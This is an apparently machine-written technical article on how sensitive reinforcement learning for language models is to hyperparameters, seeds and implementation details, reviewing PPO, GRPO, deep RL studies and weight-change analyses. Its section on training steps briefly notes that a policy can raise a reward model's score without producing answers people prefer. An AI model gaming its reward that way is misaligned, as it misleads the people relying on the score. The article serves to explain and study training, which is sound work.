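# How sensitive reinforcement learning for language models is to hyperparameters and random seeds

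## What a reinforcement learning run on a language model consists of

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, something scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers developed many RL methods on video games and simulated robots. Language models first learn to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers now apply the same RL methods after this stage to make the models more helpful in conversation and better at mathematics and programming.

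RL also has a reputation for being brittle. A run that worked before may fail after someone changes a setting, a line of code or the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). How much this problem affects RL on language models depends on what happens inside a run and on which of several faults "brittle" refers to.

### One training step

RL researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it assigns a probability to each action it could take. A language model's actions are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text.

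1. The software draws a batch of prompts from a dataset, for example mathematics problems.
2. The policy writes one or more complete answers to each prompt. Each answer is a rollout. The software picks every token at random according to the policy's probabilities, so one prompt yields different answers.
3. A source of reward gives each rollout a score.
4. The algorithm turns scores into advantages. An advantage is how much better a rollout scored than some baseline, and it can be negative.
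5. An optimiser changes the model's weights so that tokens with positive advantages become more probable and tokens with negative advantages less so.
6. The changed model writes the rollouts for the next batch.

Most runs use one of two sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. This score only approximates human judgement, so a policy can learn to raise it without producing answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called the verifier checks the answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running unit tests on code. The reward is usually 1 or 0, and its reliability depends on the quality of the check.

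*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning on a language model is in some respects a simpler problem than learning to play a game. In a game, each action changes the situation the player faces next, and rewards can arrive at any moment. In the standard language-model setup, each episode is one prompt and one answer. The next prompt comes from the dataset regardless of what the model wrote, and the entire answer receives a single score.

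Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe supervised training and RL with one formula. For each text, the weights change in the direction that makes the text more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. Supervised training uses a fixed collection of texts and a coefficient of 1 for every token, while RL uses texts generated by the current policy and derives the coefficient from the reward.

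A bad update can be harder to recover from in RL than in supervised training, because the model generates the answers it trains on. A bad supervised update doesn't change the next batch, and the good examples in it pull the model back, whereas in RL the damaged model generates the answers in the next batch. If it has stopped producing correct answers to some problem, no rollout will contain one, and the scores for that problem will give the optimiser no useful information. Small differences between runs can also grow. Two runs that sample different answers at step one make different updates, so from step two onward they train on answers from different models, even if the prompts arrive in the same order.

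### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise the average reward. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. For one prompt the average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Nobody can compute this sum, since it runs over every possible answer. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

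$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

which is an average over answers that the policy itself produces. A handful of rollouts is enough to estimate it. The reward enters only as a number, so it can come from a unit test or any other procedure through which no gradient could flow.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves this average unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the answer, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the extra term cancels. It does make the estimate less noisy. With a baseline in place, the reward becomes an advantage, and the result is the form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take as their starting point:

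$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before it, and $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage. The formula averages, over all sampled tokens, the change in the weights that would make each token more likely, scaled by how good the outcome was.

Noise is still a problem. Lambert explains that the estimate is often computed from a small set of rollouts, and that it varies more when rewards are sparse, with samples scoring 0 or 1 instead of clustering.

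### PPO and the KL penalty

Rollouts cost a lot of computing time, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch. Schulman and colleagues report that doing this with the plain policy gradient often produces destructively large updates. Their remedy, proximal policy optimization (PPO), keeps track of the importance ratio, the probability of a token under the model being updated divided by its probability under the model that sampled it:

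$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

PPO then maximises

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right],$$

where $\epsilon$ is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that someone chooses before training, and 0.2 is a common value. Take a token that had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising that probability up to 0.12 and is flat beyond. If the advantage is negative, the flat part begins below 0.08. The minimum makes the rule lopsided on purpose: a token with a negative advantage that has somehow risen to 0.15 still gets its full push downward. Clipping does not hold the ratio inside the range, since updates for other tokens move the same weights. It only removes the incentive to go further.

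Every ratio is 1 on the first gradient step after sampling, so clipping has no effect until the second step. Lambert describes one to four steps per batch as common practice.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.76 with $\epsilon = 0.1$, 0.82 with 0.2, and 0.70 with 0.3. Without clipping or any penalty it was −0.39, which was negative because training on one task left the policy far worse than random. PPO therefore tolerated a threefold change in $\epsilon$ fairly well, but not the removal of clipping. The table gives only averages, so readers can't tell from it whether the difference between 0.82 and 0.76 is due to chance.

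PPO usually gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts future reward at each token. In RLHF, this setup takes a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues count four models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a reference model.

The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before RL. It serves to compute the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from the starting point (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). In effect each answer earns

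$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. With $\beta = 0.05$, a correct answer that the policy now gives 55 times as often as the reference model did would earn 0.8 instead of 1, because the logarithm of 55 is about 4. Clipping and the KL penalty thus restrain different things: clipping looks back to the model that wrote the current batch, and the penalty looks back to the beginning of the run. Lambert notes that many codebases for RLVR switch the penalty off entirely.

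### A group of eight answers

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and so saves its memory. The policy answers each prompt several times, and the group supplies its own baseline. The advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

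and every token of the answer receives this same value. The rest of the objective resembles PPO's, except that the KL penalty usually enters as a separate term in the loss and leaves the reward alone.

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem eight times and a verifier marks two answers correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Other outcomes look like this:

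| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If only one of the eight answers to a prompt succeeds, the update pushes the model strongly toward it, and if only one fails, the update pushes the model strongly away from it. When all eight score the same, the prompt contributes no learning signal because there are no differences in score to learn from.

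The advantages depend a good deal on chance. If a policy solves this problem exactly a quarter of the time, its group of eight answers will contain two correct ones in about 31% of draws, one in 27%, and none in 10%. With the same weights and prompt, a different seed can therefore change a correct answer's advantage from +1.73 to +2.65, or produce no correct answers and so no update from this problem. A batch with many prompts averages out much of this variation.

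Programmers can also implement the formula differently. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative to clipping, lists the convention for the standard deviation among the things that affect the estimate. The figures above divide by eight inside the square root, but many statistical packages divide by seven, which turns +1.73 into +1.62 and +2.65 into +2.47. This shrinks every advantage by 6% in groups of eight, which is nearly harmless, but would shrink them by 29% in groups of two. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The constant hardly matters with rewards of 0 and 1, because the smallest non-zero standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.331. But a reward model can give eight answers almost identical scores, and then the size of the constant determines whether the division turns trivial differences into full-sized advantages.

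### Four things that "brittle" can mean

Schulman and colleagues wanted a robust method, meaning one that is "successful on a variety of problems without hyperparameter tuning". People who call RL brittle often mean that it lacks this robustness, but they may also mean that results vary between seeds, that results depend on details of the code, or that runs collapse partway through. These are separate problems, and we need different observations to detect each one.

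One way to measure sensitivity to a hyperparameter is to train at many values of it, with several seeds at each, and plot the average score. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a method highly sensitive if the score changes a great deal within a narrow range of values, but warns that testing too few values can produce the same picture. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, take the average score when the method is tuned separately for each task and subtract the average score of the best single setting for all tasks. Say setting A scores 1.0 and 0.2 on two tasks, B scores 0.3 and 0.9, and C scores 0.7 on both. Separate tuning gives 0.95, the best single setting gives 0.70, and the sensitivity is 0.25. The two measures can disagree. If a method works at only one exact learning rate (the size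 of each weight change), and that rate is the same on every task, its curve is very sharp but its sensitivity by the second measure is zero.

An algorithm can perform well and still be sensitive to its hyperparameters. Adkins and colleagues ran variants of PPO more than 4.3 million times on simulated robots, and the variants that scored higher after tuning were also more sensitive. They suggest that some published improvements may come from heavier reliance on tuning. It is also hard to know in advance which hyperparameters need careful tuning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which covers control tasks and Atari games, found that most algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters, but often to different ones on different datasets.

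Repeating a run with the same code and settings but a different seed shows the spread between seeds. Performance can be sensitive to the learning rate without varying between seeds, since a rate that is far too high may make every run fail. Average performance can also stay flat across learning rates while individual runs vary widely. Adkins and colleagues average over many seeds because scores at one setting are often skewed or fall into several clusters, so their measure deliberately leaves out the spread between seeds. Testing a language model adds more variation because its answers are also sampled at random. Lambert distinguishes this evaluation noise, which can be reduced by repeating the test on one finished model, from differences between training runs, which are real differences between models. Developers take advantage of these differences by training with several seeds and keeping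 the best model, so a released model may be a poor guide to a typical run.

Results are sensitive to implementation details when two programs run nominally the same algorithm with the same settings, but their scores differ by more than seeds can explain. This can happen even if each program may be perfectly repeatable on its own. Lambert reports large differences in such details between the popular open-source tools for RLHF. For example, some teams copy the critic's initial weights from the reward model, while others start from the policy's own checkpoint or from random values, and this choice can matter a lot. Whether a choice counts as an implementation detail or a hyperparameter depends partly on documentation. Once a paper reports how it computes the standard deviation, that choice is a setting like any other. An outright bug is a separate problem, and one practical sign of it, according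 to Lambert, is a sudden drop of 10 to 20 points on knowledge tests that post-training rarely affects.

Finally, a single run can collapse, meaning that reward or accuracy climbs, then falls and does not recover without intervention. Only the curve over time can show this, and it should include accuracy on held-out problems, since the reward may keep rising while the answers get worse. Final scores can miss collapse. If every seed collapses at about the same step, the spread between seeds is small, and if the developers saved a copy of the model just before the fall, the published score may be excellent. An average over the whole run, which Adkins and colleagues use as their measure of performance, can also miss collapse, because a policy that learns fast and then collapses may get the same average as one that learns slowly and retains what it has learned.

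## Why deep reinforcement learning in games and robotics is called finicky

RL got its reputation for being finicky from simulated robots and Atari video games, the standard test problems of the 2010s. Researchers call this work deep RL because a neural network serves as the policy, the critic or both. Most of the experiments concern three kinds of brittleness: sensitivity to hyperparameters, variation between seeds, and dependence on details of the code.

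### Simulated robots, five seeds at a time

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained four algorithms with public code in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Most of their comparisons use Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over, and HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged running robot with more stable dynamics. They changed one hyperparameter at a time and left the rest at their defaults. They trained each setting with five random seeds for 2 million time steps and scored it by the average return (total reward per episode) over the last 100 episodes.

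Changing the size of PPO's policy network had the most drastic effect. With two hidden layers of 64 units, PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper and 2,201 on HalfCheetah. With layers of 400 and 300 units, it scored 61 and −1,180. Both sizes were common in the literature at the time, so a researcher could easily have picked the larger one without suspecting a problem. Enlarging only the critic did much less damage (2,704 on Hopper and 1,523 on HalfCheetah, with standard errors of around 300).

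The reason appears to be that each update to the larger policy network changed the robot's behaviour far more. A footnote in the paper reports that these updates had on average 33.5 times the KL divergence of updates to the small network. The larger network has over twenty times as many weights, and an optimiser such as Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate whatever the size of the network. PPO's clipping did not prevent these large changes. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a large network may need a different learning rate or clipping range, in which case the problem would be poor tuning rather than a limit on what PPO can train. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, explicitly caps the KL divergence of each update. In its original code, the same enlargement did little harm, with scores of 2,980 against 2,674 on Hopper and 1,791 against 1,939 on HalfCheetah.

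They also trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016, from a t-test averaged over the whole of training). Anyone who saw the curves without labels would have concluded that one algorithm was better. An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), reports the same effect for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and mentions codebases with a built-in search for the best seed. These splits show that an average of five seeds can mislead, but not how often, because ten runs can be split into two fives in 126 ways, and some of those splits will put most of the good runs in the same group.

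The choice of code also mattered. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters. The implementations scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah and 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828 on Hopper, so the third was the worst on HalfCheetah but the best on Hopper.

### Details of the code

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) looked for the source of such gaps. They compared a standard PPO program with the paper that introduced PPO and listed nine features of the program that the paper omits or barely describes. For instance, the program divides rewards by a running standard deviation, scales the initial weights layer by layer, and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training.

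They had enough computing power to test four of the nine in full. They trained PPO with all 16 on-off combinations, searching for the best learning rate each time and using five seeds. Reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate each had a significant effect, and PPO reached its highest scores only with them. The next experiment gave the same details to TRPO and took them away from PPO, with at least 80 trained agents behind each average:

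| Algorithm | Code-level details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping | yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On all three robots, the implementation details mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. They raised TRPO's score on Humanoid by 76%, to well above PPO's. A researcher who compared plain TRPO with the full PPO program would have credited the PPO algorithm with gains that came mostly from these details.

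The bottom row seems to contradict Schulman and colleagues, whose unclipped version did worse than a random policy. But Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version separately and chose policy learning rates five to seven and a half times lower than those for ordinary PPO. Clipping may therefore do more to widen the range of workable learning rates than to raise the best score, although this experiment did not measure that range. Engstrom and colleagues also found that importance ratios regularly exceeded the clipping limit. They suspect that the optimiser, more than the clipping, determines how far the policy moves, and that this contributes to PPO's sensitivity to the learning rate and momentum.

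Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, built more than 50 such choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. When they set every choice at random, the agents learned little or nothing. Even if each of 50 choices had a 90% chance of getting an acceptable value, all 50 would be acceptable only 0.5% of the time. The researchers therefore started from a configuration that worked and varied related choices together, in eight groups.

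Papers rarely mention some of the influential choices. Shrinking the initial weights in the policy's last layer, so that the robot's first movements are small and hardly depend on what it observes, raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Normalising the critic's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. The choice between two common optimisers and the exact threshold for clipping gradients hardly mattered. The usual learning rate of 0.0003 did well on all five robots, and clipping ranges of 0.2 and 0.3 did reasonably well.

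These findings are most useful to someone who plans to tune hyperparameters, because Andrychowicz and colleagues judged each value by the 95th percentile of scores among the configurations that used it, which is roughly the best result of 20 random tries. They also took the median of three seeds, so a configuration could fail on one seed and still score well.

### Smooth curves and scattered seeds

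Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that RL is mostly not finicky in the strictest sense, where a small change to a setting makes the score jump. They trained PPO and two other algorithms on small control tasks, grid worlds and simulated robots, with five seeds per setting. Almost every hyperparameter mattered. In 126 comparisons, the worst value came within one standard deviation of the best only seven times. But performance usually fell off gradually on either side of the best value, and they found almost no complex interactions between hyperparameters on the two small tasks where they checked. They did not vary the size of the network, so their results are compatible with the PPO failure on Hopper, where the network and the learning rate had to suit each other.

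Results varied widely between seeds, even at a single setting. One run might crash while another beat the best runs of a setting with a higher average. Eimer and colleagues conclude that this spread is probably a bigger obstacle to tuning than the shape of the curve relating performance to a setting. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, they report a score for which lower is better. An evolutionary search that tuned PPO on five seeds found settings with an average score of 79, but the same settings scored 465 on new seeds. Settings found by random search worsened far less, from 89 to 117. The evolutionary search's tendency to favour lucky runs therefore explains part of its worse result on new seeds.

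A smooth curve is also less helpful if its peak moves from task to task. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) reports about 108,000 training runs on 26 Atari games. The best hyperparameter values mostly carried over between two related algorithms, but not between games, and mostly not between short and long training. The ranking of batch sizes on one game could be the reverse of the ranking on another.

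### Where the trouble comes from

An RL policy generates its own training data, so an early accident affects everything that follows. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called this the cascading effect and measured it on the Atari game Breakout. They used deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the future reward of each possible action. When they fixed every source of randomness, five runs came out identical. They then let one source vary at a time. Varying the initial weights produced a final spread of 44% of the average score, and varying the random exploratory moves produced 17%. Even tiny differences in arithmetic on the graphics processor produced 12%. In each case the runs began close together and drifted apart. With only five runs per group, the percentages are rough, and few of the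 differences between them are statistically reliable.

Early failures can account for much of the spread. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) trained an agent with 40 seeds on each of several simulated robots. On a walking task, several runs had not improved after 500 episodes, and most of these did not improve in the next 500 either. The remaining runs had fairly similar scores. Bad early data or bad initial weights would each produce this pattern. Changing the data the agent collects gives better evidence. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) restricted which actions the policy explores, which substantially reduced the variation between seeds, but the method needs a reasonable existing controller to set those restrictions.

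The critic adds a different problem, because it learns from targets that it partly produces itself. In deep Q-learning the network's prediction for an action should match

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next situation, $\gamma$ a discount on future reward, and $Q_{\bar\theta}$ an older copy of the same network. Suppose the true value of the next situation is 5 and the copy predicts 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is then too high by 4.95, and training pushes the error back into the situation before it. Refreshing the copy only now and then keeps the targets still for a while, at the price of another hyperparameter. Supervised learning normally has fixed labels and avoids all this. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest that moving targets and self-collected data may largely explain why the best settings change between training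 regimes, but they did not test that explanation separately.

Some results do suggest that the critic is part of the problem. ACKTR, another algorithm that Henderson and colleagues tested, fell from a score of 1,930 to 152 on Hopper when they enlarged only its critic. Normalising the critic's targets also helped on some robots and hurt on others. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect, but are not sure, that normalisation changes how fast the critic fits its targets.

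Rewards may also be so rare that the policy has to find the first one by luck. If a policy succeeds in one episode out of 1,000, then 37% of runs will have received no reward after 1,000 episodes, and about 2% after 4,000. If training stops between those points, some runs that differ only in their seed will have had a reward to learn from and others won't, so the average across runs won't describe either group.

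The experiments offer only indirect support for this, because none of them varied the rarity of the reward while holding the task fixed. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, and in one case the pooled scores on Space Invaders formed two clusters. Points come easily in Space Invaders, so these runs look more like agents stuck with a mediocre strategy, which Clary and colleagues say can follow from unlucky early actions. The simulated robot Swimmer can get stuck in a similar way. Henderson and colleagues found that it can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without swimming properly.

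The reward's scale causes trouble because it affects the size of each update. In the plain policy gradient, multiplying every reward by ten makes the gradient ten times larger. Adam largely cancels this by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradient, but the critic still has to fit targets ten times as large, and a fixed KL penalty counts for a tenth as much relative to the reward. When Henderson and colleagues multiplied the rewards on HalfCheetah by factors below 0.01, DDPG failed to learn. Rescaling had different effects on different robots, and normalising the network's activations changed those effects, so it is hard to recommend one scale for every task.

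Finally, physical dynamics can amplify small differences. A disturbance that grows by 1% per time step is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000, the maximum length of a Hopper episode, although the robot usually falls over long before that, which ends the episode. DDPG, which explores by adding noise to its actions, had the best average of the four algorithms on HalfCheetah (5,037) and the worst on Hopper (1,632). Henderson and colleagues attribute this to exploratory noise that causes sudden falls. But unstable dynamics do not explain the spread between seeds in general. PPO's 95% confidence interval was much wider on HalfCheetah (1,920 to 4,165) than on Hopper (2,589 to 2,847), the less stable robot.

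Each of these five causes implies something that researchers can check on a language model:

1. The policy generates its own training data, so early luck compounds. Runs that differ only in their seed should drift apart as training goes on, and should drift less if they all train on rollouts from one fixed policy.
2. The critic learns from targets that move with its own predictions. Replacing it with a baseline that needs no training should make runs steadier.
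3. Rewards are rare, and the policy must find them by chance. The share of seeds that fail should rise as the starting policy's success rate on the task falls.
4. Reward scale interacts with step size. Multiplying every reward by a constant while leaving all other settings alone should change the result.
5. The environment amplifies small differences. Changing one early action should alter the final score more often in long tasks where the environment responds to each action than in tasks that consist of a single answer.

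## What starting from a pretrained model changes

The simulated robots started with random weights and no useful skills, whereas RL on a language model starts with a policy that already writes fluent text and can often solve some of the training problems. In the standard setup, the policy writes one answer per prompt and receives one score for it. These differences weaken most of the five classical causes of brittleness, but they make the outcome depend heavily on the starting model.

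### The classical causes in single-answer tasks

Pretraining does the most to reduce the problem of rare rewards. A policy that picked tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000 would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 3 × 10²² tries. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) measured this on one of Meta's open Llama models after supervised training. At each step after the first token of an answer, the most probable token held about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 together held over 90%.

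Whether these plausible answers include correct ones depends on the task. If a policy solves a problem one time in four, about 90% of groups of eight answers contain at least one success. At one time in fifty, only 15% do, and at one in a thousand, only 0.8%. Pretraining therefore solves the problem of rare rewards only for tasks that the model can already sometimes do.

The critic becomes optional because the reward comes once, at the end of the answer. The algorithm can treat the whole answer as a single action and compare its score with a baseline computed from other answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does. This baseline is noisy when the group is small, but it contains no learned prediction whose errors could feed into later targets.

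Reward scale also matters less under GRPO. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any constant factor in the rewards, so rewards of 0 and 10 give the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. When PPO includes the KL penalty in the reward, larger rewards still make the penalty relatively weaker.

The environment no longer amplifies small differences, since appending a token to a text has one known result. An early token can still decide the outcome, for instance when the first line of a solution commits the model to the wrong method, but nothing outside the policy's own text reacts to that token until the text is scored. In multi-step tasks, where a program or an opponent responds to each action, the environment amplifies small differences again.

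Language-model runs normally start from the same checkpoint, which removes the random initial weights that drove runs apart in the Breakout experiment. Runs can still drift apart because the policy generates its own training data. A new seed changes the sampled answers, the initial weights of any randomly initialized critic, and often the order of the prompts.

### Plain REINFORCE against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether language models still need PPO's protections against noise and large updates. They ran RLHF on summaries of forum posts (the TL;DR dataset) and helpful and harmless dialogue (HH), using Llama-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

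Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time in an average batch. Removing both clipping and the importance ratio did no harm and perhaps helped slightly. Clipping was rare partly because the researchers took two gradient steps per batch, and clipping has no effect on the first. The rarity of clipping shows that the policy moved slowly at an ordinary learning rate, but it doesn't show how much higher the rate could go before clipping became necessary.

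They also varied λ, a PPO hyperparameter that controls how much the advantage relies on the critic. At λ = 0, the advantage at each token depends on the critic's prediction one token later. At λ = 1, it uses the reward the answer received, and the critic serves only as a baseline. Relying more on the critic reduces noise but adds the critic's errors to the update. Reward rose with each increase in λ, from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and 1, so in these runs the critic's errors did more damage than the extra noise.

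The main comparison was between PPO and REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992. The version of REINFORCE tested treats the whole answer as one action and uses the average of past rewards as its baseline. A variant called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

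| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient per token, critic as baseline only | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

Simple methods clearly can work in this setting, but the evidence that they beat PPO is weaker. On HH with Llama, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for RLOO, which suggests that PPO had converged to a poor policy that better tuning might have prevented. The researchers tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, and the table gives no spread across seeds. The Pythia runs also lasted only 393 to 600 steps, so they are little evidence of whether these methods stay stable over the thousands of steps of some later reasoning runs.

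### How little the weights change

If a pretrained policy needs only modest corrections, RL should leave most of its weights nearly unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after RL. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised training. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO for over 8,000 steps, directly from a pretrained model, left 86% of the weights unchanged.

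They then repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. In the run that used PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, the restricted version scored 72.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 69.8% for the original. About 90% of its weights ended at the same values as in the original. Updating the frozen weights was therefore unnecessary for the improvement, although nobody could have known which ones to freeze without first doing the full run.

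Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small changes mainly to training on text to which the policy already assigns high probability. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from ready-made pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left only about 7% unchanged when those answers were unlike the model's own. The KL penalty made little difference in GRPO, which left 69.8% unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

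About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in a run with a different seed, compared with 37% expected by chance. However, this comparison appears to have used DPO on a fixed dataset, which would leave out the feedback loop that makes RL runs drift apart.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the unchanged weights are partly an artefact of rounding. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. A stored weight near 0.01 can change only in increments of about 0.00006. If the optimiser moves the weight by 0.000001 per step, it may need about 30 steps in the same direction before the stored value changes.

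Using a check suited to this format, Zhu and colleagues found that RL still left more of the weights unchanged than supervised training did, 36% to 92% compared with 0.6% to 19%. But most of the unchanged weights showed up as changed when they raised the learning rate. RL at ordinary settings therefore seems to move many weights by amounts too small to register, rather than leaving them untouched.

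They also compared five models that different teams had trained with RL from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and algorithms. Of the weights in one middle layer that changed in either of two runs, 55% to 60% changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds fewer changed weights after RL, but it describes different RL models as taking random shortcuts through the space of possible weights. The two findings can both hold if runs change many of the same weights in different directions.

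Another line of work limits the update in advance. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

Here $r$ is the rank, which is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the update. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 8,192. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study led by John Schulman at Thinking Machines Lab, starts from the idea that post-training data contain far less information than the weights can hold. A reward of 0 or 1 supplies especially little information, at most one bit per answer.

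The *LoRA Without Regret* experiments covered ranks from 1 to 512 and a broad range of learning rates, in both supervised training and RL. In RL, even rank 1 could match full training. This is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that the changes made by full training had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, because full training can produce an update of much higher rank than the task requires. For example, a large update in one direction plus tiny changes scattered elsewhere would have nearly full rank.

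Small weight changes suggest that RL is easier here than in robotics, where it must build the behaviour from scratch, but they don't guarantee stability. When Zhu and colleagues forced LoRA updates into the directions that account for most of the pretrained weight matrix, for instance by scaling up the learning rate, training often collapsed early.

### Random rewards that raise scores

Depending on the starting model, even a meaningless reward can appear to work. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model. Correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewards for answers that matched an incorrect label by 24.1. Random and incorrect rewards did not produce similar gains in Llama or in OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

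Random rewards should have no effect on the model on average, because every answer has the same chance of a positive or negative advantage and the updates cancel out. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement from random rewards to clipping, which biases the updates towards behaviour that was already likely.

The net effect of clipping is to favour tokens that were already highly probable. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token that had probability 0.9 when the policy sampled it has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks updates that would raise its probability. Its lower limit is 0.72. If the probability falls below that, clipping blocks updates that would lower it further but still allows those that would raise it. A token that started at 0.10 can reach both of its limits, so clipping can block updates in either direction.

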